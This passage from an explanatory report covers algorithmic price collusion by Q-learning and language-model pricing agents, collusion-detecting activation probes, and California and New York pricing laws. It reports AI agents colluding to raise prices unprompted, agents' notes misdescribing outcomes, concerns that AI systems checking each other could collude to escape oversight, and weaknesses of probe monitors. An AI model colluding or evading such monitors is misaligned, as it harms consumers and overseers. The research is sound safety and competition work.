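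Training in the audit also differed, in that it stopped after two million periods whether or not the policies had settled, and the agents restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original stopping rule. The average gain from the best response fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the fall suggests that incomplete training accounts for part of the gain found in the audit.

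Other experiments also found agents that a rival could exploit. Courthoud fixed one settled agent's policy and retrained the other from scratch, and the retrained agent earned more. Deng and colleagues' deep learners also earned more against tabular agents with fixed policies. These policies are probably more exploitable than Calvano and colleagues believed.

The audit's conclusion that there is no punishment mechanism is less convincing. All its main results are for a discount factor of 0.95 and agents that remember the last period. Calvano and colleagues had found that profits fell almost to the competitive level when they removed the agents' memory, and fell steadily as they lowered the discount factor. These effects are hard to explain if reactions to price cuts played no part. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may deter simple price cuts. Their tests cover only tabular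 Q-learning in one market with 15 prices, so they don't show whether neural-network agents learn something closer to a real threat.

### Changing partners

Another way to use several policies is rematching, or pairing an agent with a partner it did not train with. Calvano and colleagues gave agents that had settled new partners and let them keep learning, but without random exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% at first, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When the researchers turned exploration back on, the gain returned to its original level.

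Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off to see what the agents had carried over from training. They used the same kind of market with 20 prices. Agents paired with new partners that had trained under identical conditions earned roughly the competitive profit on average, and playing more periods did not raise it. When the new partner also had different costs, the profit gain was 72% lower on average than in training. Most of the remaining gain went to the lower-cost seller.

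The researchers describe this as overfitting, meaning that each policy has adapted too closely to one partner. They found that pairs that had settled at the same high price under the same conditions still responded very differently to a price cut. When they mixed agents from two such pairs, several outcomes were possible, but none was the high price that both original pairs had charged.

In their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings in the standard duopoly. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the competitive level in 7.4% of matchings. If both sellers charged the same price, an index of 0.134 would mean a profit gain of about 0.22, close to what Calvano and colleagues saw immediately after rematching. The index was almost the same, 0.138, when they matched only agents whose pairs had settled at the same price.

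Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is "a convention the pair keeps" and not a strategy that either agent has. The evidence for this is strong for frozen policies, but it shows less about whether the convention includes punishment. Rule A and Rule B both punish price cuts, yet when one seller uses Rule A and the other uses Rule B, they fail to reach the high price from three of the four starts, so two punishment rules can fail together simply because they differ.

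Real sellers would probably let their programs keep learning. Rematched agents that did so took tens of thousands of periods to recover. That would take weeks if they changed prices every minute and years if they changed them every hour. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored fairly high profits, even without exploration, but considered it too slow to be practical.

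They did find one kind of agent that kept its high prices with new partners. Like Courthoud's, these agents saw only their own last price. In markets where costs were high relative to the available prices, they earned large profits in training and nearly the same profits with new partners. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't see its rival's price has much less to adapt to. A ban on using rivals' prices would therefore have allowed the agents whose high prices carried over best to new partners.

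### The training history

The training history helps explain why the agents missed such large gains, though the final policies alone do not. As exploration fades, a pair spends nearly all its time near its usual prices, so the table entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect a handful of early visits. Late in training, an agent still tries an occasional price cut and can learn that a single cut loses money. But it almost never makes two unusual choices in a row, so it hardly ever tries the longer plans that would be profitable.

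Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this account by giving agents more prices to choose from without extra training. They expected coordination to weaken because the same experience would be spread over more situations. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 prices or more, the pairs also ended up almost exactly alike.

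The last two results may have a simpler explanation. With 200 prices, an agent's table has eight million cells, and two million periods of training can update at most a quarter of them. In *Artificial Collusion*, the best price against a rival that chooses at random is about 1.583, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.24. Calvano and colleagues' agents started with estimates based on such a rival. If the agents in the audit did too, those with the finest grids may have learned almost nothing and charged the price their initial estimates ranked highest. Their prices would then be above the competitive level without any coordination.

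Training records can also show when collusion became possible. In the two-price simulations of den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, a pair using Rule A is in equilibrium only when each agent explores less than about 29% of the time. Exploration fell to that level after roughly 12,300 periods, and almost no pairs had settled on Rule A before then.

Whether they then reached the high price together depended partly on chance. Most agents had learned to charge the low price by that time, so two of them usually reached the high price together only when both tried it at random in the same period. The chance of this was about 2% per period at first and had fallen below 0.01% by period 40,000. Both agents also had to learn to favor the high price at about the same time, since an agent that did so alone would lose money and return to the low price. This helps to explain why the result is a property of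 the pair, since each agent's policy depends on a series of coincidences that it shared with its partner.

Courthoud proposes a test that uses one firm's records and needs no access to its rivals' programs. It takes the most recent outcome of each price in each situation, calculates the best policy given those outcomes, and checks whether the firm could have done better. When the rival always charged the competitive price, the test found no better policy. When the agents were colluding, the new policy charged lower prices, but in the standard setting its profits were not significantly higher, apparently because it relied too heavily on a few noisy observations.

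The test would also miss the most stable kind of collusion. A patient seller cannot do better than Rule A when its rival also uses Rule A, so the test would find nothing wrong even though both charge the high price in every period. When the test does find a missed gain, the cause could equally be a program's ordinary mistake about demand.

### Why shared software is easier to judge

When agents learn independently, the outcome depends on policies that developed separately and may belong to different firms. Shared pricing software puts much of the relevant behaviour in one program. An inspector who could read RealPage's program would see that it used competitors' private data, and could run it for two competing landlords to see how their rents affected each other. The inspector could also look for the program's objective, which Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer from rents.

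The source code would be less informative if a vendor gave each client a separate copy that learned only from that client's profits. The copies would differ only in what they had learned, as in most simulations, so an inspector would again need every client's policy.

Some researchers would look instead at how competitors came to have such similar programs. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the simulated sellers use the same algorithm, with the same settings and available prices, and start at the same moment. It concludes that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. Eschenbaum and colleagues also advise authorities to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. Matching designs would be a reason to investigate but would not prove an agreement, since two firms could buy the same product and keep its default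 settings.

An authority that reads the policies also has a reason to keep them confidential from competitors. Salcedo argued in 2015 that well-designed algorithms will inevitably collude if each can periodically decode the other while the other stays unchanged. Calvano and colleagues cite this argument but call its practical relevance controversial.

### How AI-safety researchers use the case

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI cite pricing algorithms as an early example of AI systems colluding without anyone intending it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues argue that systems may learn to collude because it is profitable, and that the financial incentives to use more advanced and adaptive systems will increase the risk. They also worry that collusion outside markets could help AI systems manipulate people or get around safeguards. They warn that some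 approaches to AI safety may be insufficient if systems can learn to collude without our knowledge. Any approach in which one AI system checks another's work could fail if the two colluded.

The pricing simulations support part of this argument by showing that agents can reach an outcome that harms others even though no one designed them to and nothing in their code refers to it. But Hammond and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence together, including Brown and MacKay's model, in which prices rise without collusion in the usual sense. The rematching results also give reason not to assume that an agent that colludes with one partner has a general ability to collude. Simple Q-learners mostly stop charging high prices when paired with an agent they haven't trained with, at least until they have had time to learn again. More capable systems might adapt much faster, but showing this would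 require separate evidence.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, treats pricing agents as the standard case of algorithmic collusion. It defines this collusion as agents discovering, while in use, how to coordinate in a way that serves their own goals but breaks the rules their owners have agreed on. For the related problem of agents together exhausting a shared resource, it recommends testing the agents jointly in a simulation to reveal failures of the group. Joint testing would also suit pricing agents, but a single round before deployment would not be enough for agents that keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents, a joint test immediately afterwards would have found a profit gain of only about 20%, but the agents later raised their prices again.

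## Do language models collude on prices, and would looking inside them show it?

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could be much faster, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text and a firm only has to give it written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

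### GPT-4 in the standard duopoly

Fish and colleagues put language models into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Each seller was a separate agent running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which had done best in a trial with a single seller. Each period, the agent received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, so the agent wrote down its plans and insights, and the researchers included them in its next prompt.

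Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that the rival was a program. The agents could not see each other's notes, and OpenAI did not train its models on these requests. The two were therefore independent agents rather than shared pricing software, although both ran on the same model.

The researchers compared two prompts, which I will call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt repeated this aim and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 periods.

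With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, and the sellers' profit gain was about 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so the difference was not due to one prompt containing that fact about demand.

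Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers used different prompts. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. In another 12 runs, the researchers added a statement to the undercutting prompt that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. In theory, this should make threats of future punishment less effective, but the average price, 1.685, hardly changed.

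GPT-4 is now an old model, so Fish and colleagues' February 2026 replication is more informative. It used GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering, with the profit prompt. The average price at the end of 21 runs was 1.79. If both sellers charged that price, the profit gain would be about 89%, close to the 85% that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners reached, though the GPT-5.2 runs lasted only 250 periods.

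Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion in the broad sense, meaning high prices that nobody designed the algorithms to produce. They separately tried to determine from the agents' notes and price changes whether a reward-punishment scheme supports the prices.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were classified as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt, and those agents also charged more.

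This is only a correlation, and a language model's stated reasons may not have produced its answer. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights, and let it set a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower.

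Deleting the insights could have changed prices by itself, but it cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, so the written plans do influence prices. The effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers also changed plans only in periods 2 to 13, so the experiment is weak evidence of what kept prices high 250 periods later.

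The price records are weaker evidence of punishment. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous period, and about half of any change carried over to the next period. With the undercutting prompt, it lowered its price by only 0.02 for the same cut. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

Such a response probably would not deter anyone from undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.62 for a single period, as in Calvano and colleagues' test. The undercutter gains 0.032 in profit. An agent with the profit prompt would respond, on average, by lowering its price by about 0.016, then 0.008, and so on. By the demand formula, this would cost the undercutter roughly 0.017 in total, about half of its gain. The estimate comes from price changes that happened to occur, so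 it may understate the response to a large, sudden cut. Forcing such cuts would be a better test.

### Markets with different models

In most of these runs, both sellers used the same model, but real competitors may buy from different vendors. In September 2026, Lee tested the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek in a four-seller version of the market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Reasoning was turned off or set to the minimum. The agents received a shortened profit prompt and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, and the results below cover the last 50 periods.

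| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

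The four GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices were too high. The prices kept drifting, mostly to around 3, where many buyers bought nothing. These sellers used GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model than the GPT-5.2 that Fish and colleagues used, so the results describe particular models and settings, not the companies' products in general.

Gemini sellers did the most to raise prices. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices in these markets fell for about 30 periods, and then the Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed them. Because markets with Gemini sellers started at high prices, they tended to settle at high prices too. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini tripled the profit gain, from 0.24 to 0.73.

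The sellers that raised the price did not profit the most. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent gap gave each DeepSeek seller a profit of about 0.186 per period, 22% more than the 0.152 for each Gemini seller. Claude also earned more than Gemini in the markets they shared, and DeepSeek earned more than Claude, both by smaller margins. GPT earned less than any model it was paired with. Lee compares the overall pattern to price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and its followers win customers by charging slightly less. A firm that noticed its model was earning less might switch to another, the kind of choice Luo and colleagues' meta-game was built to study.

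Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The changes in individual mixed markets are also uncertain, since none remained statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the seven comparisons. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of models that chose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that mixed pairs in that study also colluded about as much as matching pairs, and that telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion.

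Retaliation does not seem to explain why prices stayed high in Lee's markets. After period 30, Gemini sellers responded to a rival's new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Both had responded about half the time in the first 30 periods, so early retaliation may have discouraged some later cuts. But the DeepSeek sellers kept undercutting Gemini and profited from it.

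The agents' notes are a poor guide to whether they are keeping prices high. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of periods, Gemini's in 26% and Claude's in 4%, yet prices were much lower in DeepSeek's own markets than in Gemini's or Claude's. Among Fish and colleagues' agents, more mentions of price wars were associated with higher prices. A seller can mention a price war because it is avoiding one or because it is already in one.

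The notes could also be wrong. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, every seller's opening price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave. But each earned only about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 0.54, 16 times as much, by cutting its price to 1.80.

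### How a probe works

A model's notes can be wrong or leave out what matters, so some researchers look at its internal activity. A language model has no policy table like a Q-learner's, but it does produce thousands of numbers, called activations, as it processes each piece of text, and researchers can train a probe on them. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, build one to detect collusion as follows:

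1. They run discussions in which they have told some agents to collude, and label each agent as a colluder or as honest.
2. They record the activations from the middle layers of the model at the end of each agent's public message.
3. They find the weighted sum of these numbers that best separates the colluders from the honest agents.
4. They calculate the same weighted sum for an agent the probe has not seen. A higher score means that its activity looks more like a colluder's.

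Collusion involves more than one agent, so the researchers then combine the group's scores. One rule takes the highest score. Another, for groups of four with two suspected colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and −0.1, the first rule gives 2.4 and the second gives 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. The researchers treat the group as suspicious if the result is above a chosen threshold.

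The usual measure of success is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5.

Rose and colleagues' test collection, NARCBench, has a core set of 50 committee decisions. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients will receive a liver. Two of the four members have private instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because a donor to the hospital has asked them to. The two agree on an approach in a private channel and then argue their case in the open meeting. Each decision also has a second version in which all four members are honest.

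On the core set, the AUROC was 1.00 for all four language models with four of the five ways of combining the scores. The probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on, though less well. Across six such settings, including code review and stock recommendations, the models' best average AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. Even a high AUROC can leave many cases undetected when false alarms have to be rare. For one model with an AUROC of 0.92 in these settings, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest groups caught only 38% of the colluding ones.

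### Told to collude, or choosing to?

A probe could get a perfect score on the core set by detecting only the instruction to collude. Rose and colleagues kept only runs in which the two instructed agents both voted for their target and showed some sign of coordinating. Every colluder in the set had therefore been told to collude and had done so, while no honest agent had been given that instruction.

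In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that refuse to collude. These agents receive the same instruction to collude, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along. The tests covered committee votes and code reviews, with groups of three to eight agents. Mohsin and Rahman scored the agents before the vote because, after it, simply flagging any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990.

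| Probe and comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples, colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe after removing the instruction | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices, after removing the instruction | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into the model, against agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 |

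The published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated them perfectly, but it relied mostly on the prompt. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the code reviews and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

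Part of the drop could come from testing the probe on a kind of input it was not trained on. This problem does not affect another result, from runs in which the agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, the probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the agents colluded.

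Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents an identical prompt that described the scheme and left the choice to them; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate clear cases of joining from refusals could not rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. The probe scored 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers after the researchers removed the instruction. The activations therefore seem to contain some trace of the decision, but the probe is not yet a useful monitor. Even its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its worst false alarms were agents that had coordinated honestly.

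The last row of the table comes from a test in which no model was told to collude. The researchers trained one version of the model on replies from colluders and another on replies from honest coordinators, then gave both the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running the first version voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and those running the second never did. The probe trained on agents told to collude separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995.

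That result is impressive for a goal that appears in no prompt, but the alarm threshold from the earlier tests did not carry over. At that threshold, the probe flagged every group with the collusive version, but also 21% of the groups with the honest version. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but found only 14% of the colluding groups. The test covered ten scenarios, and Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probe may have detected something in the colluders' replies other than a goal.

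### Would a probe find sellers that were never told to collude?

None of these experiments involved pricing. In each, either a prompt described a collusive scheme or the researchers had trained a collusive goal into the model. Fish and colleagues' sellers were told only to maximise profit, and had no scheme to accept or refuse and no private channel. A probe that detects a forbidden instruction would have nothing to detect in these sellers, and it is unclear whether they have anything like the goal in the last row of the table.

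Two small tests of unprompted collusion gave discouraging results. Rose and colleagues used pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work but could not exchange enough information to check it properly. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as having at least one colluding agent. Probes trained on the committee decisions separated these rounds from honest ones with an AUROC of between 0.49 and 0.73, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly, a problem similar to telling genuine from spurious collusion among sellers.

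Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 when they applied it, without retraining, to an earlier set of episodes from the same kind of task. A simple classifier based on the agents' word choices scored 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Pricing agents may not discuss theirs openly. In Lee's markets, "collude" or "collusion" appeared in about a third of DeepSeek's notes but in only 0.1% of GPT's.

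Pricing agents could still provide a good test. Half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and the other half between about 1.6 and 2.2, although all the sellers had received the same instructions. A researcher with access to the activations could train a probe to tell the two groups apart, much as Mohsin and Rahman trained one on free choices. But each seller's prompt includes past prices, so the probe might learn only to detect that prices are already high, just as a monitor that scores a committee after the vote can use the result. To avoid this, the researcher could score the sellers before the markets diverge, or reset the runs, as Fish and colleagues did, to compare sellers with identical price histories.

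Such a probe might also have to compare sellers instead of scoring each one separately. Among Q-learners, the high price depended on the combination of two particular policies and could not be detected from either one alone. We don't know whether this is also true of language models. They can reach high prices with no shared training history, which suggests that some of the tendency lies in each model. But DeepSeek sellers behaved very differently alongside Gemini than alongside each other.

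Getting access to the models' activations would be another obstacle. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever runs the monitor can see every agent's activations, as a company can when it runs all the agents itself. Competing sellers would each run their own agent, often through a provider that does not show customers the activations. Providers could run probes on their own models, but in Lee's market where each seller used a different provider's model, a monitor would need data from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

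## Which laws and tests could reach collusion without an agreement?

The renters who sued RealPage could point to its contracts with landlords and the private data it pooled. When two sellers' separate programs learn to charge high prices, the sellers have no contract with each other and share no data, so the agreement that the Sherman Act requires is missing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes a 1993 Supreme Court decision that called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

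They also quote Stephen Breyer, who gave a practical reason for this as an appeals judge in 1988. He thought such pricing undesirable but saw almost no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. A programmer can change which data a program uses and which payoffs it compares, so such an order would be easier to carry out with software, though it might not be sensible.

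### Two laws aimed at shared software

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law, by adding rules on the "common pricing algorithm". According to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, this is any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" a price or other commercial term. The law forbids two things:

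- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade
- using or distributing one and coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A plaintiff has to show only that an agreement is plausible, and need not offer facts that tend to rule out independent action. California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight drew attention to this change in a letter to the gasoline industry, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, summarise the ban on agreements as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". The law firm Pillsbury notes that a companion law, SB 763, raised the penalties.

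An earlier draft of the bill might have reached further because its definition, as given in a California State Assembly committee analysis, covered any process that handles the same or very similar data and performs a similar function. Two separately owned Q-learners that read the same market prices could arguably have met that definition. The final version omits that wording. The bill's author narrowed the definition to spare typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025).

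New York's law, signed in October 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning software that collects rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. It is illegal to operate or license such software and thereby knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the software's recommendations counts as having joined an illegal agreement, so the state need not prove any contact between landlords.

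Both laws leave out most independent learning:

| Situation | California's AB 325 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Two shops with different programs that learn from each other's posted prices | No common program and no agreement | Does not apply to shops |
| Two shops with copies of one program, each learning from its own sales and the other's posted prices | Possibly a common pricing algorithm, but legal without an agreement or coercion | Does not apply to shops |
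| Landlords whose separate programs use only their own data | No competitor data | No data from other landlords |
| Landlords whose shared program pools their private data | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Illegal if they act knowingly or recklessly |

Baek and colleagues' simulated Boston landlords each learned only from their own records, yet their rents rose. They would break neither law. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers probably wouldn't either. Two firms that give the same language model each other's prices may be using a common pricing algorithm, but they have not agreed to anything.

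### The Kalibrate suit

On 22 June 2026, three drivers sued the fuel-pricing company Kalibrate in a federal court in California, along with several large fuel retailers, including Marathon, BP, Circle K, 7-Eleven, Walmart and Albertsons. The suit is among the first under AB 325, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The retailers run more than 1,700 stations, about 10% of the state's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026). The drivers want to represent everyone who has bought petrol at the retailers' stations using Kalibrate since June 2022.

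*Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, a complaint Economides filed as the drivers' lawyer, alleges that stations give Kalibrate their confidential costs and sales volumes and let it make as much as 90% of their pricing decisions. Kalibrate allegedly uses rivals' private sales data to estimate how many customers a station would lose by charging more. Its interface also has options to start or follow a "restoration", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time.

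These claims are about shared software, and Kalibrate disputes the central one. According to an article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, Kalibrate's public materials say that it keeps customers' data separate, trains its models on customer-specific data and lets users reject recommendations. The complaint acknowledges that Kalibrate has described its pricing as "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer", but argues that the company's advertising contradicts this. One advertisement offers stations "complete visibility on your competitors".

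Even if Kalibrate is right, its software may be a common pricing algorithm under AB 325, because the law does not limit competitor data to confidential data. The rivals' pump prices that each station entered might therefore count. The drivers would still need to prove an agreement. They allege that each station's contract with Kalibrate was one, and that the stations also had an understanding with each other. Their case would be much weaker if each station's copy of the software had learned high prices separately, even though they would have paid just as much.

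The estimates of harm are also shaky. Economides puts the average overcharge at about 6 cents a gallon, rising to 30 cents where many stations use the software, but he extrapolates both figures from the German study. The 30-cent figure is 4.5% of the pump price, which implies a price of about $6.67 a gallon. The increase in Germany was about 3 euro cents a litre, or 11 to 12 euro cents a gallon, and it isn't clear why that amount should grow with the price of petrol.

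The German increase also appeared only where every station in a small market had adopted the software. In the California areas listed in the complaint, the defendants control between 26% and 41% of stations. Other stations there may use Kalibrate too, since the company advertises that it serves eight of the ten largest US fuel retailers. As local evidence, the complaint alleges that Albertsons' prices rose by 3 to 4 cents a gallon at one California site after it adopted the software.

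The case may not test AB 325's easier pleading standard, because a judge might decline to apply it. The drivers rely only on California law, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* points out, but they sued in federal court. Federal courts normally apply their own rules about what a complaint must contain, even to state-law claims.

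*Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026) reported on the suit on 25 June. By then, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the defendants had responded to requests for comment. Canada was already investigating by July 2024, when the Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order for Kalibrate's records on its pricing guidance and the information it gives stations about their competitors.

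### What an authority would need to see

To reach independent learners, an authority would have to look for something other than an agreement. The main proposals differ in what it would have to observe:

| Proposal | What the authority must observe |
|---|---|
| Prohibit certain properties of pricing programs | The code or the learned policy |
| Test programs in a simulated market | A working copy of each program and a realistic model of its market |
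| Audit each seller's records | Prices, sales, the chance of each price, and a range for the seller's costs |

Harrington proposes making it illegal to use pricing programs with certain properties, even if the sellers had no agreement. He argues that an authority can examine a program, whereas a court cannot read a manager's mind. To find the properties, researchers would train programs in simulated markets and compare those that learned to collude with those that learned to compete. They would then prohibit the properties that distinguished the colluding programs and check whether newly trained programs priced competitively.

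Choosing the properties is hard. A ban on responding to rivals' past prices would rule out many punishment schemes, but it would also stop a shop from matching a competitor's price cut. The ban could even raise prices, since sellers that leave rivals out of their demand models, like those in Baek and colleagues' paper, often charge too much.

Hartline and colleagues also object that reading the source code requires expensive expert work, could leak trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned.

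Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain the programs and test them in a simulated market, which would avoid the need to interpret the code. But a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs. A program that reads the prices of ten rivals, each with 50 possible values, could receive nearly 100 quadrillion combinations. Hartline and colleagues also warn that a developer could hide collusion from a test, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected a test. Given the rematching results, an authority could also miss the high prices altogether if it tested a program without its actual rivals.

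These proposals also differ in how much judgement they leave to a court. US antitrust law treats some conduct as illegal in itself (the "per se" rule) and judges other conduct by its effects (the "rule of reason"). Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) observe in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a fixed set of tests with published pass marks would suit the per se rule, while an expert's assessment of one program in its market belongs under the rule of reason. Firms could check in advance whether they meet a fixed test, but they could also design their programs to pass it.

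### Auditing what each seller could have earned

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose examining neither the code nor a simulation, but the records a program produces while it sets real prices. Their measure is calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned per period by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

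pₜ is the price in period t, c is the cost per unit and T is the number of periods. xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold in period t at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. σ is a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged 4, charge 3 instead". The auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

Take an invented shop with a unit cost of 1 that can charge 2, 3 or 4. Half its days are quiet and half are busy. The shop and its rival both charge 2 on quiet days and 4 on busy ones. With the rival's prices unchanged, the shop would have had these results:

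| | Units sold at 2, 3 and 4 | Profit at 2, 3 and 4 | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 12, 3, 1 | 12, 6, 3 | 2 |
| Busy day | 14, 12, 7 | 14, 24, 21 | 4 |

The shop earned 12 on quiet days and 21 on busy ones, an average of 16.5. It could not have done better on quiet days. Charging 3 instead of 4 on busy days would have earned it 24 on those days and raised the average to 18, so its calibrated regret is 1.5 a day.

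Best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure used in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned. Charging 3 every day would have earned the shop 15 on average, less than it did earn, so by this measure it has no regret. The shop's large gain from knowing which days are busy hides its failure to compete on those days. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example in which one seller can recognise buyers who would pay little, charges them a low price, and charges everyone else the same high price as its rival.

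Calibrated regret does not penalise sellers whose prices move together for a legitimate reason. For example, two hotels can both charge more when they know demand is strong, as long as each hotel's price is its most profitable response to the other's price at those times.

### Why auditing sellers one at a time can work

To calculate a seller's regret, an auditor needs to know which customers the seller would have won or lost at each price, but not how its rivals set their prices. If every seller's regret is close to zero, none could gain much by replacing any of its prices while the others kept theirs. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that the market is then close to a correlated equilibrium, which is like a competitive equilibrium except that sellers can respond to shared information.

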